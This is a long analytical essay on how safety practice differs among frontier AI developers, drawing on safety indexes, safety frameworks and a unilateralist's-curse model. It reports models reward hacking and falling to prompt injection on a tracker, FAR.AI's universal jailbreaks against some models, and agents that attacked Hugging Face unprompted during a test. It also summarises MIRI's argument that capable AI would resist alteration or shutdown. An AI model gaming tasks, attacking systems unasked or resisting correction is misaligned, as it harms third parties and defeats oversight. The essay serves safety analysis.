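# How much safety practice varies among frontier AI developers, and whether it matters which one leads

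## What is being compared, and what would make a difference decisive

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. There are few such companies, most of them American or Chinese. They all make similar general-purpose models that write, program, answer questions and carry out increasingly long tasks on their own, but their safety practices differ much more. Some publish detailed rules on when a model is too dangerous to release, and let outsiders test their models. Others have published no such rules.

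Two nonprofits have done the most to measure these differences. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of outside experts gives the companies letter grades. SaferAI gives percentage scores to the companies' written safety policies, as in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Both have found wide gaps, but a wide gap in scores could go with a narrow gap in risk, or the reverse. Whether the gaps matter affects where a safety researcher should work and whether a careful company does any good by racing the careless ones.

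### The companies

The Summer 2026 edition of the index covers nine developers. Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok) are American or American-owned. Alibaba Cloud (Qwen), DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) are Chinese, and Mistral is French. Grades range from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

SaferAI works from a different list of companies because it rates published safety policies, and some companies have none. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies that had published such a policy by the end of 2025. Only five of the nine companies in the index are among them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the five is Chinese. The other seven companies with policies are Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, the coding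 startup Magic, Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and not all of these train models near the frontier.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

These published policies, called safety frameworks, describe how a company will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its models. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September.

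Most frameworks are built around an if-then rule. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the next threshold, Critical, if it could, say, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

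Most of the other companies wrote their frameworks after promising governments that they would. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, and four more joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text, which contains eight numbered commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. It would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and say what it would do on reaching one. In the extreme case, the companies undertook "not to develop or deploy a model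 or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

All of this is voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", and may change its approach later if it publicly explains the change. But outsiders can check whether a company kept its promise to publish a document by a certain date, and the nine developers in the index already differ on this.

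| Developer | Signed at Seoul, May 2024 | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| OpenAI | Yes | Preparedness Framework |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Meta | Yes | Frontier AI Framework |
| xAI | Yes | Risk Management Framework |
| Mistral | Yes | None by December 2025 |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu | None by June 2026 |
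| Alibaba Cloud | No | None by June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | No | None by June 2026 |

Mistral missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework, which fell at a summit in its own country. In December 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still included it among the signatories without one. Z.ai's chief executive called robust safety measures imperative in the Seoul press release, but two years later the company still had not published a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not promised to publish one.

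Having a framework also commits a developer to less than it sounds. METR found that all twelve frameworks it compared cover deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a plan for updates. Only nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Seven include an intention to test in a way that draws out the model's full abilities. Provisions that could stop a product are therefore rarer than provisions that describe a process. The frameworks also address different dangers. Cohere's deals with malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, while Google DeepMind's covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and models that work against their makers.

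### Four areas of practice

A company's care shows in four places, and a company can be strong in one and weak in another.

Security mainly means preventing theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the filters and monitoring that the company applies to its own service, so one theft can undo much of its other safety work. Weights can also be stolen before release, which is why OpenAI's framework requires security controls on a model with High capabilities while it is still being developed.

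Outsiders can see more of developers' testing before release than of their other safety practices. Anthropic tested its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model for biological risk in three ways, which METR describes. It ran uplift trials to measure how much access to the model helped novices, checked how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. A company that ran only LAB-Bench would learn far less, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping a person do it.

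Staged release means giving access first to a few trusted users and later to more, so that problems surface while the company can still withdraw the model. The opposite is an open-weight release, such as Meta's release of Llama 3 in 2024, in which anyone may download the weights and nobody can recall the model afterward. The earliest stage is internal use, when the company's own staff start using the model before any customer does. The Future of Life Institute has criticized OpenAI over this stage and wants it to evaluate the risks of internal use before its staff use a model widely, rather than after.

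Governance determines who can block a release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the risks of the company's models, but leadership can override it, and the index's first recommendation to OpenAI is to remove that power. The panel could not establish which internal body, if any, can halt a release at Google DeepMind without the executives' agreement.

### Promise, practice and outcome

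In each of the four areas, companies can differ in what they promise, what they do, and how their models and systems turn out. People easily mix these up, which causes a good deal of the confusion about which company is "safest."

Promises are the easiest to compare because they are public, but they keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Four of the companies at the top of the index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approaches a red line, and some now make the pause depend on what competitors do. Any ranking of promises therefore needs a date. Many promises are also too vague to test. The SaferAI study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concluded that their wording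 makes it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

Practice is harder to see than policy, and it can fall short in ways that reading the policy would not reveal. Meta's whistleblowing policy scores reasonably well on its text, but the Future of Life Institute reports that the company actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement, which tends to defeat the policy's purpose. xAI's framework relies on quantitative benchmarks more than most, as the index's reviewers ask of other companies, but the reviewers found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, and without one the benchmarks are not much of a safeguard. Practice can also be better than policy. Z.ai has no framework, but it has some working arrangements for responding to incidents and limiting threats from internal use. The index rightly describes stated commitments as "an unreliable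 proxy for actual safety practice", although much of its own evidence on practice comes from what companies publish or choose to disclose in a survey. Five leading companies first took part in that survey only in the previous edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

People ultimately care most about outcomes, but the evidence on them is the thinnest. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI systems, launched a public tracker in late 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the main results. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's two best-known models in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But two other Google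 models did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. They were compromised in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases. Because Google's poor and good results came from different models, some of the variation may be between a company's products rather than between companies.

Cheating on a benchmark is also far less serious than a catastrophe. The disasters that safety frameworks exist to prevent have not happened at any company, so we can't compare developers' records on the outcome that matters most. A careless developer can have a clean history because it was lucky, or because its models were never capable enough to do much damage. Any claim that one developer would handle very advanced AI more safely than another has to be extrapolated from their practices and from smaller outcomes like Gray Swan's.

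### When a difference is decisive

A well-known model in the theory of collective risk shows what hangs on this. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of parties each of whom can take some step alone, with effects on everybody. All of them want the common good. The step has a true value *V\**, which none of them knows. Each forms an estimate, equal to *V\** plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the step is in fact harmful, so that *V\** is negative. The chance that a given party wrongly thinks it worthwhile is

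*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V\**),

where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, and the chance that at least one of *N* parties does so is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V\**)^*N*.

If *V\** = −1 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single party goes ahead wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one party does so is about 50% with four parties and about 79% with nine, the number of companies in the index. This happens even though nobody in the model is greedy or biased towards action, because the party with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. Their remedy is that anyone who finds themselves alone in favour should hold back, for example by deferring to a majority of those who could act.

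This model applies naturally to AI developers, with the step being to train an AI system past some dangerous level of ability, or to release one. But it assumes, among other things, that everybody acts for the common good. In a footnote to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) allow for self-interested parties, who can go wrong in two further ways. Their own interest may diverge from the common good, or they may overestimate what they stand to gain. Commercial developers are exposed to both, so the figures above probably make them look safer than they are.

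The other assumption is that the value of the step is "independent of *who* undertakes" it. This is reasonable in the paper's own examples. Sulphate particles cool the planet by the same amount whichever of twenty nations releases them, and rabbits would have overrun Australia whichever landowner had imported them. Training a very capable AI model may be different, because the outcome depends on whether the company can keep the weights from thieves, how hard it looked for dangerous behaviour, who gets access first, and whether anyone inside can stop the launch. If developers differ enough in these respects, the step has one value, *V*<sub>A</sub>, when company A takes it and another, *V*<sub>B</sub>, when company B takes it, rather than a single *V\**.

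A developer's identity is decisive in the strong sense when replacing developer A with developer B changes whether the step is worth taking, so that *V*<sub>A</sub> is positive and *V*<sub>B</sub> is negative. It is decisive in the weak sense when the replacement changes the risk several-fold, whether or not it also turns a worthwhile step into a harmful one. Neither sense implies the other. A step may still not be worth taking after its risk is cut to a tenth, and when a step is very close to break-even, a slight difference in care is enough to change whether it is worth taking.

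The strong sense matters because it would overturn the advice that comes with the curse. If the step has the same value whichever company takes it, a company that alone favours going ahead should suspect it has made a mistake. If the value differs between companies, that company could be right, because going ahead might be good when it does so and bad when its rivals do. But every company can tell itself this. None can observe its own *V* without error, and a company's opinion of its own carefulness is among the least trustworthy estimates involved. A form of the curse therefore remains, because the company most likely to go ahead is the one that most overrates its own care. This is the best reason to want outside measurements.

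The replacement in these definitions must also be fair, meaning that company B takes company A's place with an equally capable model, at the same moment and under the same competition. Ratings compare companies in their current positions, some at the front and some well behind, so part of what looks like a company's character may be due to its position. For example, some of the companies that weakened their pause pledges gave competitors' behaviour as the reason. A trailing developer with an admirable policy might also weaken it once it had a lead to protect.

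## Three views on whether it matters which developer leads

People disagree about how much the value of a step in AI development depends on which developer takes it. Anthropic's leaders think it depends a great deal, and the company gives this as its reason for building frontier models. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, thinks every developer falls so far short on safety that replacing one with another would change little. Several of the panelists who grade companies for the institute's index agree, as does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI safety for two decades. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, reports large differences but concludes that the worst-protected models determine the risk for everyone.

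### Careful companies at the frontier

Anthropic's argument in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is mostly about research. It gives four reasons why safety researchers need frontier models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to correct its own answers against a written list of principles, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only people working with them will be able to show it. In testimony to the US Senate that July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2023), said that "the danger and the solution to the danger are often coupled."

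These are reasons to have a frontier model, and they apply equally to a company in third place. Anthropic seems to have seen it that way at first. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began releasing it once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. It also did not publish most of its work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up the field.

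The better-known argument comes from Anthropic, which calls its position a "calculated bet" in a passage that Lawfare quotes. Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, the world is better off with "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than with less careful developers in their place. The bet succeeds only if powerful AI would arrive on roughly the same schedule without Anthropic and whoever took Anthropic's place would be substantially less careful.

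Amodei defends the second view at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the probability of disaster from building AI depends on developers' choices and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Whether criminals can misuse a model depends on its safeguards and how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can look inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He writes of these risks that, with the right choices, "we can make them very small". His view implies that *V*<sub>A</sub> and *V*<sub>B</sub> can differ enormously.

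He also claims that one careful company changes the others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says rivals can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. His most specific example is hiring. Many recruits have told him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

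Amodei rejects the simpler view, often attributed to Anthropic, that the safest company must win. He writes that the Race to the Top does not mean "rushing to build safe AI" before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He thinks the strategy works better for a leading company, which can do more to raise the others' standards, but he concedes in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He is more concerned about which country leads than about which company does, and he opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do.

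Critics have disputed both parts of this argument. The researcher Andy Matuschak, in his notes on the 2023 statement, found no discussion of the incentives that would push Anthropic's founders, funders and employees to accelerate, and no account of why other companies would pay attention to its safety work. The hiring story answers the second complaint, though it rests on Amodei's word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), accepts that the hiring effect is real and usually good. He worries a little that candidates cite whatever practice they think will make them fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits. His main objection is that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so induces others to do both. That is a poor trade if Anthropic's "top" is, as he thinks, "still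 woefully inadequate", and it is unnecessary if a company can set an example from second place.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind make much milder claims. When The American Bazaar reported on the December 2025 edition of the index, it carried a statement from OpenAI that the company shares its frameworks, evaluations and research "to help advance industry standards". Google DeepMind said it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". OpenAI's statement resembles the Race to the Top, but neither company claimed that the world would be worse off if a rival led. (xAI's reply, apparently automated, was "Legacy media lies.")

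The same article includes outside support for a real divide. Sabina Nong, who investigates AI safety at the Future of Life Institute, said "we see two clusters of companies in terms of their safety promises and practices". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were in front, in that order, and five others formed the next tier. The July 2026 edition shows the same break, with a slightly larger distance between third and fourth place than between first and third. But Nong was describing promises and practices, which doesn't establish that the clusters also differ in the chance of a disaster, and her institute's president doesn't draw that conclusion.

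Someone who holds Anthropic's view should expect safety practices to differ widely between companies, with gaps that last from year to year and show in how models behave as well as in policy documents. They should also expect good practices to spread from the leading companies to the rest, and the careful company to sometimes lose business because of its caution. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue, or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", at many points. The clearest recent case is from November 2026, when, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. It also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before using a newly trained model in research on its successor, and moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to safety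 and alignment work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is a significant delay in this industry, though small next to the safety problems he describes.

### Every developer falls short

Tegmark argues that competition puts companies under pressure, "even if they have the best intentions, to always rush out new products" before a rival does (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). A careful company that takes the lead still faces this pressure, because rivals can use the time it spends on safety to catch up. To remove the pressure, Tegmark wants governments to treat AI as the US treats medicines, requiring a company to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it.

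The weakened pause pledges fit this account, as do more recent statements from the companies. The Future of Life Institute reports that by July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three set the condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms, and none offered to go first. Companies with different reputations for caution had reached the same position, as Tegmark would predict. Anthropic's delay in November counts against this account, since Anthropic didn't wait for other companies.

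Panelists who graded the companies criticized them more harshly than the grades alone might suggest. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, said on the Future of Life Institute's page for the index that companies had backed away from matching safety measures to a system's abilities. He said they now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", though he welcomed the chief executives' recent gestures towards a coordinated slowdown.

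Their strongest evidence is the index's section on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI share the highest grade, a D+, and six of the nine companies received an F. The panel judged even the better efforts "entirely inadequate". It was particularly doubtful about two areas in which the leading companies take pride, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and monitoring a model's written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention".

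The grades are harsh partly because of who gives them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panelists, including Russell and Krueger, share its concerns. A panel of optimists would presumably have given every company a higher grade. But general pessimism doesn't explain why Anthropic scores far above xAI, so the panel's leanings cast more doubt on the claim that all the companies are inadequate than on the claim that they differ.

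MIRI reaches a similar conclusion without relying on competition. Its paper *The Problem* argues that AI progress won't stop at human level, citing AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying every human in three days. It also argues that a system able to finish long, complicated tasks has to keep pursuing an objective despite obstacles, including people who want to alter it or switch it off. The objective therefore has to be the right one, and MIRI thinks developers have no reliable way to choose it. They don't design a modern model's goals but train it until its outward behaviour looks right, which leaves open what it is actually aiming at. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which favoured humans who had more offspring but produced humans who love sugar and fat and invented junk food.

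Developers get today's models to behave tolerably by trying something, watching it fail and trying again. The last step in MIRI's argument is that many of the problems of superintelligence won't appear in weaker systems, so developers would have to solve them on the first attempt, when an error could kill everyone.

MIRI's conclusion applies to every developer. It expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", and its research leaders put the probability above 90% unless governments step in aggressively and soon. Careful testing and monitoring, the habits that distinguish Anthropic from xAI, work on systems weak enough for people to catch and correct. MIRI also suggests that some precautions could backfire. A developer that rejects models during training because their reasoning looks dangerous may end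 up with a model whose dangerous reasoning is no longer visible.

Amodei responds briefly to this camp in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), calling the conviction that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". This doesn't quite answer MIRI's argument, since MIRI thinks that a halt would avert the disaster and that safe designs exist in principle. Their main disagreement is over whether lessons from current models apply to much stronger ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the developers who study them hardest will build safer systems, whereas MIRI's view implies that those developers will mostly learn how to make weak systems behave well.

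A comparison of companies could test Tegmark's version of the view. It predicts that companies will weaken their commitments at about the same time, that a company's practice will slip as it nears the front, and that serious incidents will occur at well-rated companies too. MIRI's version predicts very little about present companies, because a careful developer and a careless one could look quite different today and still fail in the same way later. Ratings therefore can't settle whether MIRI is right. Anthropic made a related concession in its 2023 statement, which said that even if safety is in fact unsolvable, all may seem well until someone builds a very powerful system.

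### The least careful developer sets the risk

FAR.AI subtitled its July 2026 announcement "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". It had run the same automated attacks on four leading models to find universal jailbreaks, which are reusable ways to bypass a model's safeguards for most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. The estimated cost of finding one varied more than a hundredfold across the models. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, while hundreds succeeded against xAI's and Google's.

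A gap like this offers little protection against a person who wants help with a weapon, because someone Claude turns away can try ChatGPT and then Grok. The safeguards on the first two models help only if something stops him before he reaches the third. FAR.AI describes this as a race in which the attacker either finds a model whose safeguards fail or first gives up, settles for something less severe, or attracts the attention of security staff.

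How much the careful companies contribute in such a race depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four models, one of them weak, and that each of the three strong ones has a 30% chance of stopping him for good, by discouraging him or getting him caught. If he tries the models in random order, he reaches the weak one about 63% of the time, so the careful companies prevent more than a third of the attacks. If he knows which model is weak, he goes straight to it, and they prevent none. Publishing a ranking of models from least to most secure makes the second case more likely, although FAR.AI did withhold some of its attacks.

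FAR.AI makes a narrower claim in the text of the announcement than in its subtitle, saying that everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest group of "reachable, frontier models". Both adjectives matter, because an attacker needs access to the model and the model has to be capable enough to help him. If the best-protected model is also much more capable than the rest, its safeguards keep the most dangerous help out of reach until another developer catches up, and the leader's safety practice matters a lot during that period. This gives a company such as Anthropic a reason to lead that FAR.AI doesn't discuss, though the reason weakens as soon as a careless rival catches up.

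FAR.AI proposes bringing the weakest developers up to a minimum standard. Alongside its ranking, it published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which consists entirely of defences that at least one developer already uses, and it suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts. Every weakness it found belongs to a known type of attack with a known defence, so it regards weak safeguards as a choice and not a technical limit. Other developers can copy these defences only because careful companies invested in them for a year or more. This partly supports Amodei, whose Race to the Top depends on careful companies showing that something is possible. But he expects competition for staff and customers to bring the others along, and FAR.AI found two major developers that had not adopted defences already in use elsewhere.

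On this view, a comparison of companies should find a wide spread, as Anthropic would also expect. Unlike Anthropic, though, this view's proponents would expect the weakest models to stay weak while the strongest improve, and real attackers to turn up disproportionately on the weak ones. FAR.AI found a spread when it measured how well four models resisted its own tools, but the movement of attackers between models is a reasonable inference from how a determined person would behave.

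### Where the views part

Much of the argument is about five questions, and a person's answers to them largely fix which of the three views they hold.

Nong's two clusters are evidence for Anthropic's view only if ratings track practice, and two changes in the latest index give some cause to doubt that they do. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta was the only American company that didn't answer the institute's survey for the earlier edition, but it answered this time, while xAI stopped answering. Meta also published a fuller safety framework between the two editions, so answering the survey doesn't fully explain its rise, but the changes in rank may partly reflect what the panel could see rather than what the companies did. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes open models because a grade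 for the developer misses the safety controls that businesses add after downloading them. That is a fair point about those businesses, but it has little bearing on people who download a model to misuse it.

The evidence on whether better safety practice leads to better outcomes has improved over the past year but is still mixed. On the Gray Swan tracker that iAfrica reported on, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for not cheating on tasks, and the two companies' models also withstood FAR.AI's attacks. These results suggest that good practice improves model behaviour, but Google DeepMind, which is also in the index's leading cluster, had one model among the worst for cheating and another that failed FAR.AI's tests. The most serious known incident of 2026 happened at OpenAI, which had the index's best grade for risk assessment that summer. During a test, a swarm of its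 agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss this as one company's failure, since similar though less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at his own company, Anthropic.

Incidents are hard to compare, though, because the leading companies run the most capable agents, probably in the largest numbers, and some of them investigate and publish what goes wrong. Tegmark can cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence that good ratings don't protect anyone, and someone on Anthropic's side can reply that a careless company with equally capable agents would have had more such attacks and disclosed fewer. Nobody has the data to show which of them is right.

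Anthropic's view depends on a stable ordering of developers, and the top three did come in the same order in the last two editions of the index. Below them, only Z.ai kept its place. The order also depends on the measure used, as Google's results show. None of this establishes whether a careful company would stay careful in a different position. Anthropic's record since it reached the front includes both a weakened pause pledge and a voluntary delay, so both sides can cite it.

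The deepest disagreement is over how much of the risk is common to all developers. As an invented example, suppose that part of the risk comes from problems no company can currently solve and part from the developer's own carelessness, and that the two are independent. Suppose also that carelessness has a 2% chance of causing disaster at company A and a 20% chance at company B. If the shared problems add only a 1% risk, the total is about 3% with A in the lead and 21% with B, a sevenfold difference. If the shared problems carry a 90% risk, the totals are 90.2% and 92%. The companies differ in carelessness as much as before, but the step isn't worth taking with either of them. People with opposite views on whether it matters who leads could therefore agree on every rating in the index.

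Anthropic's 2023 statement describes three scenarios for how hard safety will turn out to be. If it is easy, "the stakes of anything Anthropic does are (fortunately) much lower", because catastrophe is unlikely anyway. If it is impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job is to prove this and sound the alarm. The statement comes close to saying that Anthropic's own skill makes the difference only in the intermediate scenario, where safety is possible but takes a large scientific effort. As Mowshowitz observes, Amodei's confidence that the right choices can make the risks very small places him in the intermediate range, and he has to be there for Anthropic's strategy to make sense. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that the same will hold later.

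Whether the leader or the weakest developer determines the total risk probably depends on the kind of harm. Some failures mostly affect the people who chose the model. Prompt injection, for example, is mainly a danger to whoever is using the hijacked model. Nvidia's open Nemotron model did worst on that measure in Gray Swan's tests, where attacks succeeded in 94.3% of cases, but a user can avoid the problem by picking another model. When a model helps someone build weapons, the victims have no say in which model the attacker uses, so FAR.AI's reasoning applies fully.

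It is harder to say how much the leader matters for loss of control. Suppose that six developers each build a dangerous system, and that the leader has a 1% chance of losing control of it and the others 5% each, all independent. The chance that at least one loses control is about 23%. If the leader's chance were also 5%, the total would rise to 26%, a difference that hardly justifies a contest over who leads. But if the first such system determines the outcome, because its owner can use it to protect against later ones or because everyone else then stops, only the leader's risk matters, and it rises from 1% to 5%. Amodei leans towards this second case when he writes in his November essay that AI systems "pointed in the right direction" are likely to be among the best defences against AI that someone else has built carelessly. That defence would work only if the careful developer had a large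 enough lead and the careless ones left it time to act.

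## The AI Safety Index: method, grades and limits

Nong's two clusters and the panel's low opinion of the whole industry both come from the AI Safety Index, so their weight as evidence depends on how the Future of Life Institute produces its grades. The institute has published four editions since late 2024 and plans to publish two a year. In early December 2026, a year after the previous winter edition, its home page still listed the July 2026 edition as the latest.

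### From evidence to grade

The Future of Life Institute picks companies mainly from Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, as it stood on 11 April 2026. It also considers whether a company is still investing in frontier models, and it aims to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral, which is new to the index, is the only European company. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that day, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in very advanced research. A poor grade is less alarming for a company behind the frontier than for one at the front, and the index does not adjust for this.

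The institute's staff then gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. For the Summer 2026 edition, they stopped gathering evidence on 3 June, more than a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

| Domain | Indicators | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, testing by outsiders, rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, incidents, military use |
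| Safety frameworks | 4 | The published frameworks, sorted by SaferAI's criteria |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed people |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary pledges, incident reports, lobbying |

Most of the evidence is public and comes from research papers, benchmark results, interviews, press investigations and the reports that companies publish with their models. The institute also emailed each company a survey on 20 April to fill the gaps. Nearly half of the questions are about whistleblowing, and the rest are about outside testing, internal use of models and safety teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

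Seven outside experts grade the companies. Besides Russell and Krueger, they are the machine-learning researchers Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj; Robert Trager, who studies international AI governance at Oxford; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer takes the domains closest to their expertise and gives every company one letter grade per domain. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so two reviewers' grades can differ just because one cares mostly about whether a company ran trials with human volunteers and the other about whether it let outsiders test its models. The scale is absolute, so in principle all nine companies could get an A.

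The letters convert to numbers as in American universities, from 4.3 for an A+ through 4.0, 3.7 and 3.3 for A, A- and B+ down to 0 for an F. A company's result *D* in a domain is the average of the reviewers' numbers, and its overall score is the average over the six domains:

*S* = (*D*<sub>1</sub> + *D*<sub>2</sub> + *D*<sub>3</sub> + *D*<sub>4</sub> + *D*<sub>5</sub> + *D*<sub>6</sub>) / 6.

The domains count equally, although some have four indicators and one has ten. If reviewers weighted indicators evenly within each domain, one existential safety indicator would count two and a half times as much as one information sharing indicator.

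The published letter grades appear to be rounded down, since each company gets the highest letter whose value its score reaches. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7, and every score below 0.7 is an F. Some grades therefore depend on a few hundredths of a point.

### Where the companies differ

| Developer | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
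|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
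| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Companies differ most in governance, where Anthropic has a B and four companies have an F, and least in existential safety, where nobody does better than a D+. This is partly because any willing company can do much of what reviewers reward under governance, such as publishing a whistleblower policy. Willingness isn't enough in existential safety, because nobody yet knows how to control a system far more capable than people. The pattern is consistent with the view that the companies differ a lot in conscientiousness and much less in whether they could handle such a system. It doesn't prove this, because an F in existential safety covers any score from 0 to 0.69 and so could hide differences between companies.

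Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from outside the two domains that deal most directly with catastrophe. In those two, risk assessment and existential safety, the companies have the same letter grades, and the Future of Life Institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead in risk assessment for testing more broadly and using a wider range of outside testers. Anthropic is ahead by a full grade in governance, by about two-thirds of a grade in both current harms and information sharing, and by one step in safety frameworks. Anyone who prefers Anthropic to OpenAI because of the index is therefore mainly preferring its openness, its company structure and its models' everyday behaviour.

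Current harms is the only domain that the institute describes as covering demonstrated outcomes, and Nong's two clusters are much harder to see there. Anthropic has a B-, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the leaders, each have a C. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no safety framework, but their C- is only one step lower and well above Meta's grade.

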